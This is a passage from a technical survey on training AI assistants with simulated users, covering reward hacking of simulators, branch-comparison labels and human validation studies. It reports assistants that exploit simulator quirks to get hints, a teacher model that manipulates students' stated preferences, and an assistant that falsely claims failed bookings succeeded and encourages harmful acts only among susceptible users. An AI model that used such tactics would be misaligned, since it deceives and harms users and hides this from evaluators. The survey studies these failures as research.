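Training on one stored set of pairs stops this process early. It can still reinforce a trick that the stored replies contain, but the assistant can't try new versions of it. In the offline version of CollabLLM, GPT-4o wrote the candidate replies, so the trained model could only pick up tricks that GPT-4o had used. DPO also keeps the assistant close to a frozen reference copy, whereas REFUEL keeps it close to the previous round's assistant, so the reference drifts too.

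*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared these kinds of training on the document and maths tasks from CollabLLM, with Gemma-3-4B as the assistant. In the two interactive versions, the assistant held new conversations with a small Qwen model as the user. The researchers only prompted the Qwen model in one version and also fine-tuned it in the other.

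| Training | Documents (BLEU) | Tokens per document conversation | Maths (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.2 | 2,470 | 82.3 |
| Offline DPO, as in CollabLLM | 33.1 | 2,380 | 82.3 |
| Interactive, prompted user | 26.1 | 4,000 | 89.3 |
| Interactive, fine-tuned user | 34.6 | 2,270 | 91.5 |

Offline training changed little. Interactive training with the prompted user made the assistant clearly worse at documents than it was without training. Wang and colleagues explain that prompted users accept bad work and reveal the reference answer too early. The training score for documents measured similarity to the reference text. The user's prompt contained that text, so an assistant that got the user to reveal it could raise its score by copying it. That would be exploitation, but the final scores don't establish that this happened. Training with the same prompted user raised the maths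 score by seven points, so the problem was specific to the document task.

The fine-tuned user, which Wang and colleagues describe as aligned with human behaviour, learned from messages written by a larger model, Qwen3-235B. That model also played the user in the test, so the assistant in the last row was trained with an imitation of the user it was tested with. The table shows that training with one simulated user can harm performance with another, but it doesn't show which of the two behaves more like real people.

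Their paper also proves a limit on how far simulated and real results can differ for a fixed assistant:

difference in total reward ≤ R_max · [ H δ₀ + (H − 1) δ₁ + … + δ_{H−1} ]

H is the number of turns, R_max is the largest reward per turn, and δₜ measures how far the simulator's probabilities for the next message differ from people's at turn t. If δ is the same at every turn, the bracket is 3δ for two turns and 28δ for seven. It grows quadratically because every turn adds a reward. If only the ending is scored, as in most branch comparisons, the same argument gives 2δ for two turns and 7δ for seven.

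The limit offers little protection against exploitation because δ is an average over the conversations that this assistant has with people. A quirk in the simulator barely affects δ if only one conversation in a hundred triggers it. After training, most conversations may trigger the quirk, which would make δ much larger even though the simulator hasn't changed.

Rollout noise doesn't normally produce such a steady drift. A lucky rollout may favour a useless habit in one round, but fresh rollouts in the next round are as likely to count against it. Over 16 rounds, equal pushes in one direction add up to 16 times a single push, while pushes of the same size in random directions typically add up to about four times a single push.

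The exception is a lopsided case like the guessed code, which wins most single-rollout comparisons even though its average score is lower. Repeated rounds of these comparisons would push the assistant towards guessing even with a realistic user. Averaging nine rollouts per branch reverses that push, but when the assistant is being pushed to exploit a quirk of the simulated user, averaging only makes the push more consistent.

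### Simulated users that give hints away

The vague question that earns a full specification is close to a problem that Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, had to solve. They trained a small model whose only job is to question the user when a customer-service assistant runs into trouble with a tool. Its reward is the amount by which the user's answer raises the probability that the model gives to the user's true goal:

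reward = (1/L) · [ log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation) ]

L is the length of the goal in tokens. If the user recites the goal, the reward is close to its maximum regardless of the question. Deng and colleagues report that with an overly helpful user, the model tends to "hack the reward" without learning to ask good questions. They therefore trained with a strict user that reveals information only when a question is specific and relevant.

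With this training, the assistant succeeded in 17.8% of tasks, compared with 15.4% without questions and 14.9% with an untrained questioner. The trained model also asked about 1.3 questions per task instead of 4.2. The gain is modest, but one would expect a model that had learned to fish for hints to ask more questions.

A strict simulated user can also be unrealistic. Some people answer a general question with everything they want, and an assistant trained with a simulator that never does this learns to avoid a question that works with those people. Developers can use logs of real conversations to estimate how often people volunteer information.

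An assistant can learn to exploit a simulated user's ordinary mistakes, which are common. According to *MultiVerse* (2026), τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, found errors in 40–47% of conversations with the simulated user it inherited. The share was still 16% in a new telecom setting that restricted what the simulated user could do. Most of these errors may be useless to an assistant, because it can exploit only those that it can trigger repeatedly and that raise its score.

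### Training with a more predictable user

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more predictable user is easier to exploit. LOGIGEN generates practice tasks for assistants that carry out a customer's requests in a database. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the customer. A program scores each conversation by comparing the final database with the correct one, so there is no judge to trick.

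Zeng and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen-32B on the same tasks, one with the simulated customer at temperature 0.1 and the other with it at 1.0. During training, they repeatedly tested both assistants on τ²-bench, both with DeepSeek-V3.2, the customer model used in training, and with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

| | Trained with the customer at 0.1 | Trained with the customer at 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
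| Training reward | Higher, and rises faster | Lower |
| Test with DeepSeek-V3.2 | High throughout | Stable |
| Test with GPT-4.1 | Rises, then falls | Stable or rising, and higher in the end |

On the retail tasks with GPT-4.1, the score of the assistant trained at 0.1 peaked around step 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply. Neither its training reward nor the test with DeepSeek-V3.2 showed this drop. A developer who tested only with the training simulator would have kept training past the peak and chosen a worse assistant.

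Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking" and suggest that the assistant learned phrases that get extra hints from DeepSeek-V3.2. The higher training reward alone doesn't show that, because a predictable customer is also easier to serve. The later fall in the assistant's score with GPT-4.1 is better evidence, because it means training removed something that had worked. If the assistant had only learned skills that were useless with GPT-4.1, its score there should have levelled off.

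However, the assistant may have lost ordinary flexibility. A customer who always answers in the same way gives it no practice with odd or incomplete answers, and a skill that is never rewarded can fade. Such narrow training would produce the same curves. The experiment also appears to have had only one training run per temperature, and neither GPT-4.1 nor DeepSeek-V3.2 is a real customer. The result therefore shows that the assistant specialized in a harmful way to one simulated user, and exploitation is a plausible explanation. Comparing transcripts from step 650 and the end of training would help test that explanation, especially if the customer volunteered more information in the later ones.

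This also affects how to interpret LOGIGEN's main result. Its 32-billion-parameter assistant completed 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, up from 40.7% for the original model. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. The developers trained the assistant at temperature 1.0, which held up better in the experiment. But testing with the training simulator did not reveal the decline in that experiment, so LOGIGEN's result doesn't rule out a similar one.

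### Steady labels and easy targets

Lowering the temperature makes rollouts agree more, which is attractive when each branch gets only one or three. It also magnifies small effects of wording. If the simulated user's reaction depends on a choice between two words, and one has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

p^(1/T) / [ p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T) ]

Suppose a simulated user at temperature 1 gives a free hint 55% of the time for one phrasing of a question and 45% for another, and the hint decides whether the code works. At temperature 0.1, the rates become 88% and 12%. With one rollout per branch, the better phrasing wins 30% of comparisons and loses 20% at temperature 1, but wins 78% and loses 1% at 0.1. The labels become very consistent, and training on them teaches the assistant which phrasing gets hints.

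Using the same simulated users in both branches makes the comparison less noisy without lowering the temperature. Several different models can also play the user, as Zeng and colleagues recommend. A trick that works on only one of four models then gets the assistant about a quarter as much reward, and may no longer be worth using a turn on.

Making users more difficult is less reliable. Bao and colleagues trained assistants with masked customers, with mixtures of masked and clear ones, and with masking that increased over time. Under standard reinforcement learning, none of these methods improved service to masked customers over training with clear customers by more than the variation between runs. The masking removed information that the assistant needed, so it had less to learn from.

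It also helps to test assistants with a variety of user models. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses nine that were not used in training. Assistants trained with the fine-tuned MIMESIS simulator as the user had higher overall scores with all nine than those trained with GPT-5.5. This improvement is unlikely to come from a trick that depends on one model's habits, but it could come from one that exploits a habit common to most language models, such as excessive patience.

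### Changing what the user wants

An assistant can also raise its score by changing the simulated user's answers to suit the scoring. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to teach simulated students, some of whom preferred stories and others hands-on activities. The teacher earned an extra reward for finding out which kind of student it had. After each turn, a separate language model, the classifier, estimated the probability of each preference from the conversation.

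One version of the reward increased with the classifier's certainty, whether or not the classifier was right. In a conversation from this version, the student says "I love stories and games", and the teacher replies "I actually prefer hands-on learning too". After the student agrees that it learns best by doing things and the lesson continues with playdough and a pump, the classifier can be certain but wrong about how the student prefers to learn.

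Gemini 1.5 Pro judged which teacher adapted better to the student's preference. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won against a teacher trained without the extra reward.

| Extra reward for | Students who prefer stories | Students who prefer activities | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty of the classifier | 0.5 | 96 | 48.25 |
| Increase in the probability of the true preference | 94 | 56.5 | 75.25 |

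The teacher treats every student as a hands-on learner, which the average of 48.25 doesn't show. Wan and colleagues describe this "controlling behavior" as an attempt to convince the classifier, which would make it a way to fool the judge. But it also depends on the simulated student, which gives up its preference after one sentence. A student who insisted on stories would leave the classifier less certain and the teacher with less reward. Some real students would also give in to a teacher, so the behaviour is partly manipulation.

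Paying for the true preference removes the advantage of changing the student's mind. It matters how the reward adds up, too. If a is the classifier's probability for the true preference, paying a − 1/2 after every turn means that each extra turn earns up to another half point, even when there is nothing left to find out. Teachers trained this way dragged their conversations out. Paying only for the increase at each turn avoids this, because the increases add up to

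(a₁ − a₀) + (a₂ − a₁) + … + (a_T − a_{T−1}) = a_T − a₀

and this depends only on where the conversation starts and ends. A final score for the whole branch has the same advantage, provided that the scoring rule doesn't reward length in some other way.

### Manipulation that could work on people

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that an assistant trained to maximize the user's approval can learn to manipulate and deceive. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in four settings: talking to a therapist-like chatbot about a bad habit, booking a trip or a table, asking for advice about a risky step, and discussing politics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the roughly 128,000 opening situations, and most of the simulated users were Llama models that rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10.

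In each round, the researchers marked the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad, trained the assistant on them with KTO, and collected new conversations with the updated assistant. Llama almost always behaved well at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, and users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage drinking, gambling and even violence when users wanted that encouragement. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

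Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users give sensible ratings and left only a few who rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these few were 2% of users, the assistant learned to identify them from their descriptions and give harmful encouragement only to them. It kept giving everyone else appropriate advice, so it lost no reward from them. At 2%, someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with the users who reward harm. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

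The researchers tried two main remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on standard safety tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting, although the assistant stopped lying about bookings, it more often discouraged users from booking at all, which was harder for the filter to detect.

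Little of this is clearly simulator exploitation. A real customer can't see a failed tool call either, and would probably be pleased to hear that the booking had succeeded until they found out it hadn't. The simulated reaction is realistic, and the fault is in treating a rating given during the conversation as the final score. In the advice setting, however, the simulated users who took the risky step then had a good experience, which the researchers call unrealistic. An assistant that learns to encourage the step is therefore relying on a reaction that most people may not have. The study had no real users, so it can't show how often the learned tactics would work on people. Williams and colleagues argue that a small susceptible minority is enough, and the experiment in which only 2% of users were susceptible supports this.

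The booking example is a reason to score branches on what happened instead of what the user believes. If the score depends on whether the booking exists, a false claim earns no credit. A longer window would do the same only if the simulated user eventually found out. JOSH and LOGIGEN already score conversations with such checks. But these checks cover only the result, so an assistant that gets there with free hints still receives full marks.

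## Whether the gains reach real users

Tests with simulated users can hide a failure, as they did for the LOGIGEN assistant that kept its score with its training simulator but got worse with another. A more direct test is to train several assistants the same way, changing only the simulated user, and let people use them. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did this with two of the assistants they trained. Training with a role-played simulator brought no gain that people could detect, while a fine-tuned simulator brought a modest one.

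### Four simulated users, one training method

Every assistant started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The simulated users were versions of the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and each had a short summary of what a real person had wanted from a WildChat conversation.

- The first role-played user follows the prompt that Wu and colleagues wrote for CollabLLM, and writes every user message itself.
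- The second follows the same prompt, but the conversation opens with the real person's first message.
- The third also has a randomly drawn persona, such as an impatient user, a careless typist or someone who asks side questions.
- The fine-tuned user learned from the user messages in about 269,000 WildChat conversations, much as UserLM did. It also starts from a real first message.

The training method was GRPO, group relative policy optimization. For each task, the assistant holds five conversations of up to five turns with the simulated user. Two language models judge how helpful the assistant was in each whole conversation, on a scale from 0 to 10. Training then makes all the assistant's replies in a conversation more or less likely, depending on

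(score of this conversation − average score of the five) / standard deviation of the five

One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations. In the version with personas, all five conversations in a group had the same persona, so no conversation lost merely because its user was more difficult. Using the same simulated users in both branches also prevents this.

This method gives equal credit to every reply in a good conversation, including any bad ones, while a branch comparison tests one reply at a time. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about branch pairs. In both methods, the simulated user's reactions influence which replies training favours, so unrealistic reactions can distort either. But a two-turn branch comparison gives the simulated user fewer chances to react unrealistically than a five-turn conversation does. The assistant also can't try new ways of exploiting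 the simulator when it trains on stored pairs.

### Results with judges, simulators and people

Suh and colleagues tested the assistants in three ways. In WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, the assistant writes only the last reply. Three judge models not used in training then check the reply against about 11 requirements. In the cross-simulator test, each assistant talks with each simulated user, and the two judges from training score the conversations, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

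For the third test, 283 paid participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. In each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better reply and continued the conversation from it. The last row of the table gives the share of these choices that each trained assistant won against the untrained one, with a tie counted as half a win.

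| Test | Untrained | Role-played user | With real opening | With personas too | Fine-tuned user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildBench, requirements met | 51.1% | 53.6% | 56.6% | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| Score with the first role-played user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Score with the persona user | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Score with the fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
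| Score with a second fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |
| People's choices against the untrained assistant | | 50.6% | Not tested | Not tested | 58.1% |

The 95% interval for the 50.6% is 46.5% to 54.9%, so training with the role-played user may have helped or hurt slightly. The interval for the 58.1% is 54.3% to 61.8%. When people compared the two trained assistants directly, they chose the one trained with the fine-tuned user 57.3% of the time.

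The two assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 with the first role-played user, so a developer who tested only with that user would have concluded that the simulators were equally good for training. With the fine-tuned user, the assistants scored 72.9 and 82.5. One of them had trained with that user, which gives it an advantage. But the difference was just as large with the second fine-tuned user, which learned from later WildChat conversations with other assistants and which neither assistant had trained with.

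The cross-simulator test ranked these two assistants in the same order as people did, but it greatly overstated the weaker one's improvement. With either fine-tuned user, the assistant trained with the role-played user scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, although people saw no improvement. Because the judges were the same as in training, some of those 12 points may come from tricks that work on those judges. On WildBench, with new judges, the assistant gained only 2.5 points. A gain with an unfamiliar simulator is therefore more convincing if the judge is unfamiliar too.

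These results don't distinguish exploitation from real skills that suit only one kind of user. The assistant trained with real openings and a role-played user did fall further behind at each turn when talking to the fine-tuned user, while the gap stayed about the same with the role-played user it was trained with.

### What real openings, personas and size add

People compared only the simplest role-played user with the fine-tuned one, and these two differ in more than fine-tuning. The role-played user wrote its own opening messages, while the fine-tuned one took them from real people. On WildBench, the assistants trained with these two users scored 7.9 points apart. Real openings account for 3.0 of those points, and personas for another 1.1, which could be chance. The remaining 3.8 points are the gap between the fine-tuned user and the best role-played one. People might therefore have seen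 a smaller difference if the role-played user had started from real messages.

The advantage also depended on the task. It was largest for creative writing, at 12.9 points, and there was no clear difference for maths or coding. The study with people covered only writing, so its results may not apply to tasks like the tokenizing request.

Using a larger model to simulate the user improved the resulting assistant only when the simulator was fine-tuned. Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the persona user with newer Qwen3 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of the WildBench requirements, compared with 57.7% before, and neither change was statistically significant. Assistants trained with fine-tuned users of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter user beat the one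 trained with the 14-billion-parameter user in 56.8% of comparisons. A more capable model may just be better at writing like an assistant, whereas fine-tuning gives it human messages to imitate.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so the intervals don't include variation between runs. The simulators ranked in the same order on WildBench when the main comparison was repeated with an even smaller assistant (1.5 billion parameters), so the result is less likely to be due to a lucky run.

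Training an assistant to evaluate a simulator is expensive, so Suh and colleagues also looked for cheaper measures. Simulators whose messages resembled real ones in meaning and length, and which ended conversations at the right point, tended to produce better assistants. Similarity in word length or capitalization did not predict better assistants. The role-played users almost never ended a conversation when the real person had. This could matter when comparing branches, because a user who never leaves can't penalize an assistant for wasting time.

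### Why CollabLLM did better with people

CollabLLM also learned from a role-played user, yet people preferred it to the untrained model. Wu and colleagues had 201 paid participants write the same three kinds of document with one of three assistants: the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. After at least eight turns, participants rated the document and the conversation from 1 to 10.

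Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. The first figure equals the percentage-point difference between the shares of people who rated their document "very good", which were 56.9% with CollabLLM and 39.3% with the untrained model. It therefore seems to measure how many more people gave the top rating, not how much the average rating rose. The paper gives no confidence interval, but the percentages fit groups of about 60 people, which would make the 95% interval roughly 0 to 35 points. The result is encouraging, but the true effect could be small.

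The comparison with the prompted model shows more about what CollabLLM learned, because both asked questions. People finished 15.6% faster with CollabLLM, and one participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". Training seems to have taught CollabLLM something about which questions are worth asking, though someone also complained that it asked for information they had already given.

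The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues | Role-played condition, Suh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated user | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B with nearly the same prompt |
| Hidden goal | A complete reference article, for documents | A short summary of what the person wanted |
| Simulated turns | Up to two after each candidate reply | Whole conversations of up to five turns |
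| Training | Each reply scored by an average of three rollouts, then DPO or PPO | GRPO on whole conversations |
| What the score rewards | Task success, little text to read, interactivity | Helpfulness |
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Training tasks | Documents, code and maths | Anything people asked for in WildChat |
| How people judged | Ratings of one assistant over a whole conversation | A choice between two replies at every turn |

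The scoring rule is one plausible explanation. CollabLLM earned points for being interactive and lost points for long text, and people found it more engaging and finished sooner. Suh and colleagues took their rule from a helpfulness prompt that doesn't reward saving the user's time. Wu and colleagues had used that prompt only to grade immediate replies, as an alternative to their own method. Participants often found the resulting assistant's replies thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points. Both assistants may have learned what their scores rewarded, but perhaps only CollabLLM's score matched what people wanted.

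The way people judged could also matter. Someone choosing between a finished draft and a question has to decide before answering the question, so the choice has the same weakness as a label with a window of zero. Both assistants then continue from the chosen reply, so they share the benefit of a useful question. In the CollabLLM study, people saw where an assistant's questions led and rated the result. Choosing between replies can detect some improvements, since the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won under this method, but it may miss the kind that branch comparison is supposed to find.

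Several other differences could have contributed. CollabLLM was trained on document writing, the same kind of task people later tested it on, while the other assistants were trained on all sorts of requests. Its simulations were shorter, which left less time for unrealistic behaviour, and its score was tied to particular replies. GPT-4o, a stronger model, also wrote the candidate replies in CollabLLM's first training data, so CollabLLM may have picked up some of GPT-4o's habits regardless of how the simulated user reacted.

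Neither study tests these explanations with people. Wu and colleagues compared different windows, and different scoring rules for immediate replies, with the rest of the setup fixed, but they did this only on the document task and tested the resulting assistants only with simulated users. The most useful experiment would be to train CollabLLM twice, once with its role-played user and once with a fine-tuned one, and have people rate whole conversations with both versions. The CollabLLM study shows that training with a role-played user can help people under favourable conditions, but not how much more a better simulator would have helped.

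The conditions were also favourable because participants had instructions to make a genuine effort, for example by answering the assistant's questions, and to share their notes gradually instead of pasting them all at once. The simulated user had similar instructions to start out vague and provide information when asked. People outside a study may ignore questions, which would hurt an assistant that relies on them, so the instructions limit how far the CollabLLM result extends. They probably don't explain the disagreement with Suh and colleagues, who modelled their study on this one and may have given similar instructions.

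### More varied users, tested with people

Personas can also come from an automatic search. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) introduces Persona Policies, instructions that change how a simulated customer communicates without changing what the customer wants. A language model repeatedly edits a program that writes these instructions, and the search keeps the versions that produce the most human-like conversations.

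Part of the search score comes from a classifier that learned to tell people from ordinary simulated users by 19 features of their messages, such as length and politeness. A simulator that only has to fool a classifier may find odd behaviour that the classifier happens to accept, a general risk of training simulators against an opponent. The other part of the score guards against this by treating each conversation as a point defined by its 19 features and measuring

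distance = average distance from each real user to the nearest simulated one + average distance from each simulated user to the nearest real one

The first term is large if the simulated users leave out some kinds of people, and the second is large if some simulated users don't resemble any real person. In a blind test, human raters judged the resulting simulated customers to be human 80.4% of the time, about as often as they did real people. They judged the default simulated customer to be human 46.5% of the time.

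A simulated customer that passes for a person may not make good training material, so Chopra and colleagues also trained two assistants. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-4-31B to imitate the replies in successful customer-service conversations, without comparing branches. One learned only from conversations with the default customer, and the other from a mixture that included the new personas.

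In a live test, 36 people played customers in 239 chats. The assistant trained with personas succeeded in 36.4% of its chats, compared with 29.5% for the other assistant. Chopra and colleagues call this a 23% improvement, which is the relative change. The absolute difference is 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +19 if the chats are independent. Each person took part in several chats, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The share of chats in which people reported unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2%, which is also promising but not conclusive.

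As in the CollabLLM study, the setting nudged people towards behaviour that the assistant had practised handling. At each turn, a language model showed participants two suggestions, one to cooperate and one to doubt, withhold information or push back. Participants wrote their own messages and could ignore the suggestions, but the suggestions probably still made them more resistant than they would otherwise have been, which favours an assistant trained with resistant customers.

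### Tests that stop at other simulators

Chopra and colleagues also tested their assistants with four deliberately difficult simulated customers from another research group. In retail tasks, adding personas to the training raised average success from 21.3% to 25.0%, or six more successes in 160 conversations. For assistants trained on both retail and airline tasks, success with the default customer was 65% whether or not the training included personas. Success in the live chats was only about half as high, which suggests that the default customer makes the work look much too easy, although the live chats used a somewhat different set of tasks.

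*MIMESIS* has the broadest test of this kind. Its developers trained a user simulator first on human conversations and then on people's own accounts of why they wrote each message. Finally, they trained it to produce 13 behaviours they had found in real conversations, such as moving the goalposts or failing to answer a clarifying question. They then used GRPO to train one assistant with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, and tested both assistants in eight environments with nine simulated users that neither had encountered before.

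The assistant trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5, and the one trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1. The MIMESIS-trained assistant scored higher with all nine user models, four of which were purpose-built simulators, and its lead ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test doesn't separate realism from difficulty, because an assistant might learn more from any demanding user, even one that demands things no person would.

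The same paper also compared simulated customers with human ones in τ-bench, using GPT-5.5 as a fixed assistant. The assistant's success rate was 63.6% with human customers and between 82.4% and 84.4% with three leading general-purpose models as the customer. With the purpose-built simulators, it was always within 10.3 points of the rate with humans. These simulators are therefore closer to people in overall difficulty, but a simulator can match people on that and still favour the wrong reply.

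*MIMESIS* also describes a way to get more training signal from each conversation. The simulator writes private thoughts before each message, and another model turns these thoughts into advice about the assistant's previous reply. Training on the advice raised the average score to 31.1. But if the simulator misrepresents what people care about, the advice will too.

Wang and colleagues used their calibrated simulated user for training, but tested the results only with the larger model that the simulated user had learned from. Long and colleagues trained a simulated client to make their counsellor fail, and tested the counsellor only with simulated clients.

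| Remedy | Result with people | Result with other simulated users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on real messages, Suh and colleagues | Chosen 57.3% of the time over role-played training | 82.8 against 73.0 with a second fine-tuned user |
| Personas chosen by hand, Suh and colleagues | None | 76.8 against 74.7 with the same user |
| Personas found by search, Chopra and colleagues | 36.4% against 29.5% success, could be chance | 25.0% against 21.3% with difficult retail customers |
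| Human messages, reasons and difficult behaviours, *MIMESIS* | None | 29.5 against 26.1, better with all nine |
| Calibrated user, Wang and colleagues | None | Better with the model it learned from |
| Client trained to make the counsellor fail, Long and colleagues | None | Small or no lead in average score |

Fine-tuning on real messages has the best support, because people clearly preferred the resulting assistant. The tests with simulators justify trying the other remedies on people, but they can't replace that step. Using the role-played user led to a 12-point gain with two unfamiliar simulators but no detectable gain for people.

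### Short rollouts from real conversations

Even a fine-tuned simulator becomes less reliable as a conversation moves away from the ones it learned from. To limit this, Suh and colleagues propose starting simulations from every turn of real conversations, not just the first, and simulating only a few turns from each. To compare branches, a developer would cut a logged conversation after a user message, add two different replies, and continue each for one or two turns.

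This reduces simulator bias. The simulated user starts from a real person's conversation history, so its first reaction is more likely to be realistic. There are also fewer simulated messages in which errors can build up.

Suppose real users do better by 0.10 when the assistant writes code immediately than when it asks a question first, but each simulated turn shifts the measured gap by 0.03 in favour of the question. After two turns, immediate code still scores 0.04 higher, but after five, the question scores 0.05 higher. Running more rollouts at that length would only increase confidence in the wrong label.

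A short window can also reverse a correct label. Suppose the assistant needs answers to three separate questions before it can write working code. It asks one in its first reply and the other two in the two simulated turns. The rollout ends before it has written any code, so asking scores zero, even though the assistant would have written a correct function in the next turn. Suh and colleagues recognize this trade-off and suggest research on adapting rollout length to the situation.

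They didn't train an assistant this way, but in another experiment they trained one on single replies to real conversation histories, with no simulated user. It met 61.0% of the requirements on WildBench, compared with 61.5% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, and it beat every assistant trained with a role-played user. The single-reply assistant had an advantage on WildBench, which has the same format as its training. In conversations with the five simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the single-reply assistant, out of 100.

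Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on messages from real people, with simulated continuations adding a little more. The human study did not include the assistant trained without a simulator. Including it would show whether the continuations help enough to justify the extra work, and developers planning to use them could train such an assistant as a control.

Logged conversations also have weaknesses. The earlier replies in WildChat come from other assistants, and in the REFUEL experiments, training on stored histories worked less well than training on the assistant's own. Suh and colleagues had a model summarize each person's goal from the complete conversation, so the simulated user's hidden goal may include wishes that arose only because of something the original assistant wrote. If a person asked for a shorter text after receiving a long one, the simulated user may ask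 for a shorter text even when the new reply is already short.

### Retraining the simulator as the assistant changes

The fine-tuned user simulator in these experiments was trained on people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As training changes the assistant, the simulator has to respond to replies unlike any in its data, and the assistant may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Suh and colleagues suggest letting people use the partly trained assistant, adding those conversations to the simulator's training data, and then continuing to train the assistant with the updated simulator.

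Some drift may be harmless. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user still led by 6.0 points when the simulated user in the test was trained on later conversations with other models. But that test changed the people and the assistants they had talked to. It doesn't show whether a simulator stays realistic over many rounds of training an assistant against it. Finding out would require comparing a fixed simulator with one that developers update with new human data.

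The new conversations have to come from people, because retraining on simulated ones would teach the simulator to repeat its own patterns. They should also include the points where people gave up, so that the simulator doesn't learn only from users who liked the assistant enough to stay. After updating the simulator, developers need to run new rollouts for any pairs they want to keep using, because the existing branch values came from the old version.

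A developer can decide when to update the simulator by checking how well it predicts people's messages in new conversations. A common measure is *perplexity*, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. Fine-tuning lowered it from 7.4 to 4.2 for the main simulator. A much higher value in conversations with the current assistant would suggest that the simulator needs updating, but a normal value is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because an average can hide a rare reaction that the assistant could exploit.

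### Checking branch labels with people

To check whether a particular kind of label is right, a developer needs real people to replace the simulated user in a sample of the comparisons, because retraining only improves the simulator in general. The developer randomly assigns each person one of the two replies, lets them finish the conversation, and scores the result with the usual rule.

Suh and colleagues built an interface that comes close to this, since it shows people two replies to the same conversation. But participants choose a reply themselves, and the study measures that choice. A check of a branch label should instead assign the reply at random and measure the score at the end.

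Checking individual pairs this way would be far too expensive, so it is more practical to check one kind of comparison at a time, such as asking a question versus writing code immediately, across many requests. With success rates near 50% and 60%, 133 conversations for each kind of reply are enough to identify the better kind 95% of the time. Suh and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both paid participants $10 each, so 266 people would cost about $2,700 plus fees.

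In the invented example where simulated users answer 95% of questions and people answer 60%, asking is 0.12 better in simulation but 0.09 worse with people. With 133 people per reply, the standard error is about 0.06, so this difference of 0.21 would be easy to detect. The developer could then relabel the affected pairs, leave them out, or subtract the estimated bias from the measured gaps.

The developer should choose a random sample of branch pairs to check with real users. The largest simulated gaps are partly luck, so if the developer checks only those pairs, people will seem to disagree with the simulator even when it has no bias. For a fair comparison, the developer should run new simulated rollouts for the sampled pairs and compare people's results with those.
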